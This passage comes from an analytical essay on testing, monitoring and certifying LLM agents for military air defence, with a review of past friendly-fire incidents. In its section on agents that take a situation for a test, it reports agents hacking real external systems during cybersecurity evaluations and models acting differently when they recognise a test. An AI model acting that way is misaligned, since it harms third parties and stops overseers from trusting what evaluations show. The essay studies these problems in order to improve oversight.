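Some repetition is still necessary, because an agent that handles a raid correctly once may not do so again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted GAIA's tasks and a set of simulated airline customer service tasks five times. The paper scores consistency on each task by doubling the share of successful runs, subtracting 1 and squaring the result. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores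 0.

This consistency score stayed low for all the models, even though accuracy had risen steadily over the two years. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Order can matter a great deal in a command post, for example if the identification agent labels a track before it looks up the return corridor.

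Many of the models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. A clean record based on one wording of the commander's orders could therefore be misleading. The study covers only two benchmarks and one software set-up for each, so it doesn't show how consistent agents would be in air defence.

Newer models still give different results when they repeat a task. Sediqin and colleagues examined five runs per task on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Of the 180 tasks that five agents passed on the first run, 68 had mixed results over the five runs. Claude Fable 5.1 had mixed results on 21 of the 43 tasks it passed on the first run. On the professional tasks, 18 to 46 per cent of results moved between pass, partial credit and fail, depending on the model.

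Run-to-run variation is hard to measure. In one set of 87 professional tasks, 25 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied. When Sediqin and colleagues reran a random 50 of those tasks under the same configuration, 46 per cent varied. A force that measured this variation only once could badly underestimate it.

An overall score can hide inconsistent results on individual test cases. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent went through the same tests five times. Its overall score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100, yet 16 of the 32 test cases had mixed results across the five runs. This is another reason to report results for each raid separately.

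Testers can't remove the variation by changing a setting. Many models have a "temperature" setting that controls how randomly they choose words, and at zero they should in theory always give the same answer. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, half of them at temperature zero, and found that results still varied at that setting. Small differences in how computers round numbers and group requests can change a word, which changes the rest of the run. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their length. One agent solved 34 per cent of its tasks on a typical run, but solved only 16 per cent in every one of five runs.

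### Conditions missing from the simulator

Even 30,000 independent clean runs put an upper limit on the failure rate only for raids like those in the simulator. Suppose 1 real raid in 100 involves something that the simulator omits. The agents might fail in all of those raids, so their overall failure rate could still be slightly above 1 per cent. About 300 clean runs in a simulator that omits nothing would give the same limit. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result is not evidence of performance in use without an assumption that links the two.

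Jamming is easy to simulate inaccurately. A simulator may treat a jammed radar as switched off, and agents would notice the outage. A real jammer may leave the radar working but unreliable. In the Army's Ivy Mass exercise, soldiers mistook this kind of jamming for faulty equipment. An agent might make the same mistake, or it might trust false tracks from the radar.

Deception is even harder to test for, because the simulator's designers have to think of the trick first. In the perimeter game that Ullah and colleagues built, GPT-6.1 Sol did well against undisguised intruders but often ignored drones disguised as birds. Testers would not have found this weakness in a version of the game without the disguise.

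Allied procedures can cause problems even when no enemy is involved. An allied squadron may fly back to base at a different height from American aircraft or report its position in another format. If every friendly aircraft in the simulator follows American procedures, testers will not learn whether the identification agent mistakes an ally's normal flight back to base for suspicious behaviour.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of their report for the US Air Force, says that AI models in service are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data. Testers can check part of a simulator by staging the same raid in a live exercise and comparing what the agents do in each. If the agents behave the same way, that is evidence that the simulator is accurate for the conditions in that exercise, but not for enemy equipment or tactics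 that nobody on the friendly side has seen.

### Agents that take a situation for a test

An agent may also be more careful when it thinks it is being tested, as happened with the models in Chupilkin's experiment. Its test record will then be better than its behavior in real use.

An agent can also mistake a real situation for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic described cybersecurity tests in which its testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet, and it broke into outside systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. An agent on the coast that had spent months in exercises could similarly mistake a real raid for another exercise.

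In July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. If the runs were independent, testers who had run the challenge only ten times would have had about a 43 per cent chance of seeing no such action.

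The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute was unsure how far the agents believed the situation was fictional. In October, AISI reported that in replays of the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Believing the situation was fictional therefore probably does not fully explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their better results may reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

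Running more tests does not solve this problem. If an agent decides early on that it is being tested and behaves accordingly from then on, all its runs depend on that same decision. Kaur argues that this limits what any number of tests can reveal about how the agent behaves outside them.

Testers can remove obvious clues that a scenario is a test, such as invented place names or perfectly tidy data, and they can replay records of real operations. They can also run the same raid with and without telling the agents that it is a test. A difference in their behaviour would show that the agents respond to being told. If they behaved the same way, they might have recognised the test both times.

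### Getting more from fewer runs

Supporters of faster fielding can reply that engineers rarely rely only on counting test runs. Engineers know something about a system before they test it, they can limit what it can do, and they can choose tests that a bad system would probably fail. All of these can reduce the number of runs needed, but they require assumptions that a simple count does not.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes a cautious way to use prior knowledge, called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only what they can justify, and the method then assumes the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with that statement. Suppose they are 80 per cent confident before testing that the agents fail less than once in 10,000 runs. About 1,700 clean runs would then make them 95 per cent confident that the rate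 is below 1 in 1,000. If they start only 50 per cent confident, they need about 3,300, which is more than the 2,995 that the simple count requires. (The two kinds of confidence differ slightly, so the comparison is rough.)

The saving therefore depends on whether the 80 per cent is justified. For a missile fuse, that figure might rest on decades of experience with similar fuses. For agents running on a new language model, engineers would have to assume that experience with earlier models still applies.

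Hard limits on actions can reduce the number of test runs much further. Suppose the agents wrongly recommend firing at a friendly aircraft in at most 1 run in 100, and a runtime constraint lets through at most 1 in 100 of those recommendations. A wrong recommendation would then reach the officer in at most 1 run in 10,000. Testers could support the first figure with 300 clean runs of the agents and the second with 300 planted wrong recommendations, all of which the constraint blocks. This takes 600 runs instead of 30,000, although the combined result carries slightly less confidence.

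This calculation assumes that the constraint works as well when the agents are wrong as it did in testing. In the coastal example it did not, because the constraint and the agents relied on the same outdated handover note. The constraint would have passed all 300 of its tests if those tests had used the correct corridor. Testers should therefore include raids in which the agents have the wrong corridor.

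Deliberately difficult scenarios concentrate testing where failures are likely. Suppose the agents endanger friendly aircraft only when a transponder is broken, which happens on 1 night in 50. If testers run 600 different raids with a broken transponder and see no failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.5 per cent for such nights and 1 in 10,000 for all nights. The limit for all nights would be too low if the agents also fail when every transponder works, or if transponders break more often in a real war. If they broke on 1 night in 5, the limit would rise to 1 in 1,000.

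A test can be even more efficient if it clearly separates a flawed system from a sound one. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that makes a bad system fail 90 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 10 per cent. A single clean result divides the odds that the system is bad rather than acceptable by nine. A standard benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the procedure made both systems fail 90 per cent of the time, a clean result would not help testers tell which one they had.

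Testers have to measure both rates. On the coast, they could build one version of the agents that follows outdated corridors and another that always looks up the current ones, then run both through the same raid. They would still be assuming that a real fault shows up as readily as the one they built in. A clean result would also be evidence only about outdated corridors, not about other faults, such as assigning the same fighters to two places.

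## Whether test results still hold after fielding

Test results describe the agents as they were when tested. Suppose the coastal command post fields its orchestrator and three sub-agents in March, after they handle 300 simulated raids without error. By June, the supplier has replaced the language model, an allied frigate has joined the network, and the agents' memory holds three months of notes. These changes make the 300 raids much weaker evidence of how the agents will behave.

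A new model version is the easiest change to notice because somebody has to install it. Schmidt and colleagues cite the US Navy, which updated the combat software of its Aegis warships at sea in 2024. Each such update calls for regression testing, or repeating earlier tests to check that a fix has not broken something else. Users of commercial models may be unable to choose when their model is updated.

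The frigate is a different kind of change because, as Richard and colleagues point out, it brings its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority as well as new data for the agents. They support reopening the approval of the whole team whenever its membership or structure changes, rather than certifying only the newcomer, because agents that are safe separately may not be safe together.

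An agent's memory can change its behaviour without a software update. If every slow, low track from the south for six weeks has turned out to be a fishing patrol, the identification agent may start to dismiss such tracks sooner. The software version is the same, so the force's records list the system as unchanged and nobody orders a retest. Wiping the memory would restore the tested agents but also remove the continuity between watches that the commander wanted. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that even agents that have not changed can misbehave in ways that testing missed.

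### A rule for the return corridor

Runtime constraints hold up best against these changes, because they check the proposed action and not the model that produced it. A rule to protect returning strike aircraft could have four parts:

- The software takes the corridor and the list of aircraft from the strike officer's own record, never from the agents' memory.
- It blocks any recommendation to engage a track inside the corridor, or within 5 kilometres of it, until every aircraft on the list has landed or the strike officer has removed it from the list.
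- The air defence officer can lift the block for a single track after identifying it as hostile.
- If the software cannot read the record, it blocks all recommendations to engage in that sector and alerts both officers.

On the night the handover note gave the wrong corridor, this rule would have blocked the shot at the damaged aircraft if it was in or near the southern corridor. The second part has no fixed closing time because the damaged aircraft was flying well behind the others.

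The rule cannot determine whether a silent track in the corridor is the damaged aircraft or a missile on the same path. It also checks only what the agents propose, so it doesn't help if they fail to recommend an interceptor that the port needs. An enemy who learned the rule could send missiles down the corridor.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) divides such rules into an assumption about what the surroundings supply and a guarantee about what the agent does. Here the assumption is that the strike officer's record is correct. If the record is wrong, the agents can keep the guarantee and still endanger the aircraft, so testers have to check the record separately. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which software accepts an agent's tool call only if it comes with a valid proof that the call keeps the contract. These proofs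 depend on a model of the world, so if that model put the corridor in the north, software could prove that the wrong shot was allowed.

Developers have tried runtime constraints on civilian agents. Bhardwaj notes in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) that one rule language, AgentSpec, has been tested on two benchmarks of web and tool use. Richard and colleagues report that evaluations now also cover add-on skills companies have released for their agents, though under a narrow range of conditions. There is no public record of a military trial on agents.

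### Contracts that allow for some failures

A language model will not keep every rule every time, so Bhardwaj proposes contracts that state how often it must. A contract lists the conditions for starting a session, the rules that apply throughout, the limits on the agent's authority and the steps for recovering from a breach. Some rules are hard, meaning that one breach breaks the contract. Others are soft, and the agent may break them if it recovers quickly. An agent satisfies the contract if two statements are true:

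- With probability at least *p*, it breaks no hard rule during the whole session.
- With probability at least *p*, whenever the share of soft rules it keeps falls below 1 − δ, that share recovers within *k* steps.

In the coastal example, a hard rule might forbid recommending fire at a track that an officer has identified as friendly, and a soft rule might require a source for every label. With *p* at 0.99, the agents could break a hard rule in at most 1 session in 100. The contract only sets this limit, and testers would still need about 300 independent sessions with no hard-rule violations to support a claim that the agents meet it.

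Bhardwaj tested the idea on seven models that gave financial advice in six-turn conversations, with GPT-4o-mini judging whether they kept 12 rules. The models kept 97.3 per cent of the hard rules with contracts in place and 96.1 per cent without them, but the difference was not statistically significant for five of the seven. These figures are shares of rules kept, not of sessions without a breach, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about two hard breaches per session even with a contract.

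The judge found about six breaches of soft rules per session with contracts and almost none without them. Bhardwaj argues that contracts make breaches visible, but the same judge applied the same rules to both sets of conversations. Either the models broke the soft rules more often when they knew about them, or the scoring was not comparable.

The theory behind the contracts predicts that drift will level off. It assumes that an agent's behaviour drifts at a steady rate α and that enforcement reduces the drift at a rate of γ times its current level, so the average settles at α/γ. If α is 0.02 per step and γ is 0.2, drift settles at 0.1. In 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2's drift score stayed near 0.08 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.17 by the last. Bhardwaj takes this as support for the theory, but the score was still rising when the sessions ended, so the result does not show where drift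 would settle during an air defence watch, which lasts for hours.

A contract does not remove the need for retesting either. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) states that a reliability certificate applies only to the mission mix, model versions and agent arrangement used in testing. Both papers report civilian experiments, and there is no public military trial.

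### Monitoring against a baseline

A force can detect undeclared changes by comparing the agents' current behaviour with a baseline. To set the baseline, testers run the same scenarios many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, which shows how much the agents' behaviour varies when nothing has changed. Monitoring software then measures the same behaviour in service.

Suppose that in tests the identification agent looked up the corridor before labelling a track in 98 per cent of cases, but in the field it skipped this step for 20 of its last 200 labels. At the tested rate, it would skip about four and rarely more than eight, so its behaviour has probably changed. The cause could be something in its memory, or just an unusually busy week. To tell these apart, testers need separate baselines for quiet nights and mixed raids.

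The changes that monitoring can detect depend on what it measures. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a "behavioural fingerprint" that covers measures such as an agent's response times and refusal rate over 30 days. Bhardwaj's drift score combines the rules an agent has broken with how far its recent mix of actions differs from a reference mix. If an agent began to label tracks before looking up the corridor, its mix of actions would stay the same, so that part of the score would not change. A separate rule about the order of steps would catch the problem.

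Many monitors also update their baseline so that they do not raise an alarm at every change of season or enemy tactics. This can hide a slow decline. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm when the lookup rate falls more than 2 percentage points below the average of the previous four weeks. If the rate falls by half a point each week, it is always only 1.25 points below that average, so it can drop from 98 to 88 per cent in 20 weeks without raising an alarm. A baseline fixed at 98 per cent, with the same margin, would raise the alarm in the fifth week.

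Richard and colleagues recommend using self-updating baselines to catch sudden changes and a fixed reference to catch slow ones. They also recommend keeping the alarm limits secret, because an enemy who knew them could feed the agents misleading tracks gradually enough to avoid setting off an alarm.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues that limits should never loosen automatically, because an attacker could provoke the loosening and because people can reverse a wrongly blocked action but not the harm from a wrongly allowed one. The second reason works for a bank payment but less well in air defence, where wrongly blocking an interceptor can let a missile hit the port. A person should still decide whether to loosen the limits, but has to do so before the raid.

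Hospitals, banks and factories monitor machine learning models, mostly by watching their input data. Monitoring agents' behaviour is newer. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which an adaptive monitor detected four kinds of anomaly, including goal drift, faster than fixed limits did. They found that few deployed systems check for drift.

### A frozen copy of the tested agents

Testers can use a frozen copy of the agents as a fixed reference, even in new situations. On the day of approval, the force saves the agents with their model, settings and starting memory. Each week, testers run the frozen agents and a copy of the fielded agents, with its current memory, on the same sample of real inputs and compare the results. They have to repeat each case because the agents' outputs vary from run to run. If the fielded agents call a silent track hostile in 9 out of 10 runs, the frozen agents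 do so in 2 out of 10, and only the memory differs, the memory is the likely cause.

When the fielded and frozen agents disagree, an officer has to examine the case, because the disagreement alone does not show which is right. The fielded agents may, for example, have learned that one radar produces false echoes in fog, which is information the frozen ones lack.

Agreement between the two copies is also weak evidence, because both may share a flaw in the underlying model. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another, using different combinations of models. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90 per cent of the missions in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap. Comparison with a frozen copy can therefore show how memory has changed the agent's behaviour, but it will probably miss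 a fault that was there from the start.

The frozen copy remains a proposal. In the closest experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, researchers compared civilian agents with and without accumulated memory and traced differences in behaviour to the memory. To try the method, a force would also need the right to keep running a commercial model after its supplier withdrew it.

### Correcting a false memory

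Suppose the strike officer notices at 03:05 that the handover note gives the wrong corridor. Deleting the note is not enough, because the shared memory still holds what the agents concluded from it, including the hostile label and the choice of interceptor.

One remedy is to restore the memory from before the error. If the last saved copy dates from 02:40, this removes the bad note but also a genuine report of a missile launch at 02:55. A more precise remedy is to record which facts each conclusion came from when an agent stores it. Software can then follow these links and withdraw everything that depended on the wrong corridor. Richard and colleagues note that few systems record such links, and that harm can occur before a correction reaches every copy.

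Testers can measure whether a correction arrives in time by planting a false corridor, correcting it and timing how long the last dependent label takes to change. If that takes three minutes and the officer has one minute to review a recommendation, the command post needs a way to pause recommendations while the correction spreads.

The published research covers civilian agents, and there is no public military trial. Richard and colleagues report that current systems often struggle to keep a correction consistent after false information has spread across sub-agents and sessions.

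### Renewing approval when behaviour changes

Several proposals would make approval depend on current evidence. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) describes certificates that an authority can suspend after a serious incident, when evidence proves inaccurate, or when a system changes beyond its approved scope. Under *ARC* (2026), a proposal for robots in care homes, approval lapses once current performance data no longer support it. Its example is a meal-delivery robot that changes only through numbered updates that have passed regression tests, so it avoids the hardest problem, which is a system that changes in other ways.

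On the coast, approval might expire after 90 days, after any change of model or network, or when a monitor's reading passes its limit. Approval should not end abruptly in the middle of a raid, and an alarm may have a harmless cause, so it would be safer to reduce the agents' role in stages while people investigate. The agents might, for example, go from recommending interceptors to summarising the air picture. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes a similar rule for routine tasks. The software may reduce an agent's autonomy without human approval, but may increase it only within limits that people have authorised in advance.

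According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), adaptation that the provider foresaw in the original assessment is not a "substantial modification" under the EU's AI Act, but continuous learning after deployment may be. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, but a force could apply the same distinction by writing down beforehand what the agents' memory may change. For example, it might let the memory change which radar the agents consult first, but not how much evidence they need to call a track hostile.

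None of these proposals has a published trial on military agents.

### Fallback controllers and pre-approved changes

Aviation engineers sometimes pair a complex controller that they cannot fully test with a simple one that can be fully tested. A monitor tracks the aircraft and switches control to the simple controller before the complex one endangers it. The US Air Force has used a related system on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, software rolls it upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

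A command post could keep a conventional program that matches interceptors to missiles, and switch to it when the agents leave their tested limits. This would be harder to do safely than in the F-16, where the monitor relies mainly on physical quantities such as height and speed, and climbing away from the ground is almost always safe. It is harder to measure whether a track is hostile, and neither firing nor holding fire is always safe. A command post also faces an enemy, who could learn what triggers the switch and cause it just before a raid.

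For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will test each one, and their risks. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

A force could similarly pre-approve a retrained radar classifier if it made no more errors than the old one on a hidden set of recorded raids. This would help the Pentagon meet its 30-day target for new commercial models, because the tests and pass marks would be ready in advance. Replacing the whole language model would be harder to pre-approve, since it could change every part of the agents' behaviour. The plan could also become outdated because an enemy, unlike a tumour, may adapt to a software update by changing tactics. Somebody outside the development team would have to keep adding new raids to the hidden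 set.

### Justified changes of priority

All these remedies depend on deciding whether a change is bad. If the orchestrator reassigns a radar from the port to the search for launchers, the order looks the same whether a new intelligence report justified it or the agent has drifted from its goal. Richard and colleagues found no accepted test for telling the two apart.

Testers can replay the decision several times without the intelligence report. If the agents still move the radar, the report was probably not the reason. *Making Agents More Consistent* suggests another check, borrowed from research on habits in animals. Testers make the goal worthless in a simulation and see whether the agent stops pursuing it. On the coast, they could tell the agents that every launcher has been destroyed. An orchestrator that kept sending radars to look for launchers would fail this check.

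Neither check works if the commander's order was ambiguous. "Protect both sites and reduce further launches" does not specify how much risk to the port is acceptable to find a launcher. Only the commander can decide that, preferably before the agents have to choose. A force can also reduce the problem by limiting how far the agents may change priorities without asking. For instance, the agents might be allowed to move one radar for up to 30 minutes, after which an officer must approve or reverse the change.

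### How often to retest

Richard and colleagues call the threshold for retesting a primary unresolved issue. To set that threshold, forces would need to know how quickly the agents' failure rate changes and why. Several command posts could run copies of their fielded agents, with current memory, through a fixed set of hidden raids every week and after every update. For each run, testers would record the model version, the age of the memory, the number of watch changes since the last reset and the connected systems. They would also record which alarms turned out to be real faults.

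If failures jumped after model updates but hardly changed in between, forces should retest after updates and could skip most of the weekly testing. If failures rose steadily as the agents' memory aged, forces would need to reset or reapprove the agents on a schedule. Suppose the failure rate starts at 1 per cent and grows by half a percentage point a month, and the commander accepts no more than 3 per cent. The agents would then need a reset or a new approval within four months.

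The retests also have to be large enough to detect a change in the failure rate. With 300 independent raids and an alarm at seven or more failures, testers would have about an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the failure rate had risen from 1 to 3 per cent. If it were still 1 per cent, they would have about a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm. Over a year of weekly retests, at least one false alarm would be likely. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a statistical method that limits the overall error rate however often testers look at the results.

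A retest of this size would not detect a rise in the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. For errors that rare, testers would have to track a more common warning sign, such as agents using an outdated corridor, and measure how often it leads to a dangerous recommendation.

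## Whether operators catch the machine's errors

Some wrong recommendations will reach officers however often a force retests its agents. The Pentagon relies on a person to make every final decision, but this protects people only if officers can recognise a wrong recommendation in the time they have. Crews of automated air defence systems have faced this problem for decades, and official investigations into the worst mistakes record what the crews saw and did.

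### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried the Aegis combat system and was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used.

The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recorded data with the crew's accounts. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But crew members had reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and some had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

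The military code probably came from another aircraft, because an operator had left the ship's transponder query pointing at the airport. Once the crew expected a fighter, some apparently fitted later readings to that expectation, which the investigators called "unconscious distortion of data". They concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. But its large displays did not show altitude, so crew members had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

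The crew would have done better to rely more on the machine's data, so telling officers to doubt their software would not have saved the airliner. Such advice could also make some mistakes more likely. On the coast, an agent might correctly label a track as friendly while a tired colleague insists that it is diving at the port.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made the opposite mistake and acted on false information from the machine. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first loss. On 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to an air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a US Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The battery queried the aircraft's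 transponder and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen aboard.

They had followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. US Central Command's investigators also concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", according to the Department of War's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry found that several safeguards had failed:

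- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. They were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit might not have shown it. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission.
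- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have those codes loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture.
- The planners who wrote the return procedures had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries could fire.

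McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, analysed the loss with a method closely related to STPA and noted that the battery depended on a single means of identification, which failed. The crew's minute to decide was therefore of little use, because they had nothing else to check the label against. They could have waited, and the British inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

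*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how a human check that commanders then added contributed to the next loss. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before each shot.

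On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor killed the jet's pilot. The officer had the authority to stop the shot but had forgotten, or had never known, what the order would make the system do.

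An Army board later recommended a reprimand for not aborting the interceptor in flight, a judgment Hawley considers hindsight. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings. In the meantime, the Air Force had withdrawn the Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley notes that if any had, the units would often have had too little time to ask for permission.

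### Rare errors among thousands of friendly flights

Patriot did well at its main job of stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine that threatened defended areas over 30 days and judged that Patriot had stopped eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

An officer approving a shot needs to know what share of shots are wrong, which can be large even when the failure rate per flight is tiny. If the software had recognised every ballistic missile but mistaken 1 sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine correct ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times in five. The actual record was much better, as about one friendly aircraft was shot down for every 20,000 sorties, but two of the 11 engagements by US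 Patriot units, or 18 per cent, still hit friendly aircraft.

### What earlier tests had missed

Testers had already found some of the faults. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how Patriot's developers had treated its human operators, reports that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. The encrypted transponder system had also performed very poorly in many exercises, according to the Defense Science Board, which was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

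Other conditions were missing from the tests. *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)*, a 2004 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office, notes that the Army had only one suitable simulator during initial operational testing. Testers could therefore examine only one battery at a time and could not reproduce the misunderstanding between a headquarters and its batteries that led to the loss of the F/A-18. The office suggested testing in joint and coalition exercises with many types of aircraft, sensors and weapons.

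Hawley also found that neither the design work nor the tests for Patriot had properly examined what jobs automation left for people, whether operators could do them, and how to train operators for them. At the coastal command post, these jobs might include noticing that a label is based on a guess, that the agents have overlooked a missile, or that a corridor is out of date. Testing only whether the officer can operate the approval screen would not cover any of these.

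Friendly fire occurred again in the 2026 campaign against Iran. In early March, US Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks, that all six crew members had survived, and that the cause was under investigation. The announcement did not describe what the operators had seen or how much of the process was automatic, so the incident is not yet evidence for or against automation.

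### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which serving personnel and software developers worked side by side. The experiments compared AI planning tools with people, and they are also relevant to how well people review a machine's work.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) describes the first as a two-week event and reports that machine support sped up decisions and improved their quality. ExecutiveGov reports that battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with only their existing tools and training, to set a baseline. Because this phase came first, practice may explain part of the later improvement. The Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software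 by having half the crews start with the software.

The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, analysed the early results of the second experiment, in July. According to the Department of War, the software's error rate was about the same as people's. It also says a small change to one tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. The researchers belonged to the Air Force, which wanted the tools, and did not work for the companies selling them.

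In the third experiment, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, about twice the share for plans made by people. *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint* (Smith, 2026) reports that six industry teams and one Air Force team took part alongside the operators. The tasks included strikes, electronic warfare, and problems in space and cyberspace. The tools factored in risk, fuel, timing and routes, and the operators kept the authority to decide.

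The viability scores measure the quality of the plans, not whether operators would have caught the bad ones. If 3 per cent of a tool's plans are not viable, a list of 30 independent plans has about a 60 per cent chance of containing at least one that is not. An officer picking at random would rarely choose a non-viable one. But a plan that omits a refuelling stop may look like the fastest on the list, so an officer in a hurry may prefer it.

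Reviewing can also use up the time the tool saves. An officer who spent one minute checking each of 30 plans would need half an hour, longer than the 19 minutes participants in the third experiment took to make their own.

Smith writes that the operators became more confident in the tools during the experiment. Their confidence may have been justified, since the best tool was very good. But the Patriot crews were confident too, and the published results do not show whether the operators trusted good plans more than bad ones. The Air Force could have measured this in the further experiments it planned for 2026 by including plans with known faults.

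### Why people miss a machine's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow a wrong instruction or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied both errors in an experiment published in 1999, in which students flew a simple flight simulator and watched its gauges. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, they noticed it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it more than half the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

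The percentages come from students in a laboratory and may be quite different for a trained crew in a command post. The second kind of error is easy to overlook there, though, because an approval screen shows only what the agents recommend.

Monitoring also weakens people's grasp of the situation. Identifying tracks by hand forces an operator to keep the air picture in mind, and an operator who only watches software do it may not. Richard and colleagues cite research in which more automation improved routine performance and often reduced workload, but left operators worse at recovering when the automation failed. In studies of remote supervision, the time available often predicted a successful takeover better than experience did.

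*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes a dilemma in which developers automate a job because the software seems to do it better than people, then rely on people to notice when the software is wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the Army's study of the Patriot losses, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

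Operators can catch a smaller share of errors when agents make fewer of them. If agents err once in 500 recommendations and an officer reviews 20 per watch, the officer will encounter about one mistake every 25 watches. Because the other 499 recommendations are correct, the officer will have reason to think that checking is a waste of time. Suppose officers catch 80 per cent of errors when the agents are wrong 1 time in 50, but only 30 per cent when the agents are wrong 1 time in 500. The share of recommendations that are both wrong and approved falls from 0.4 to 0.14 per cent, so a tenfold drop in the agents' error rate cuts approved errors only about threefold. Anyone who assumed that officers would still catch 80 per cent would expect the share to fall to 0.04 per cent.

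### Fourteen recommendations in 70 seconds

One person can also review only so many recommendations in the time available. Suppose 13 cruise missiles appear on the coastal command post's radar two minutes before they would hit the port, and the damaged strike aircraft is approaching from the same direction. The agents take 20 seconds to produce their recommendations, and the interceptors must launch at least 30 seconds before the missiles would hit. The air defence officer therefore has 70 seconds to review 14 recommendations to fire, or five seconds for each, and one of them is to fire at the friendly aircraft.

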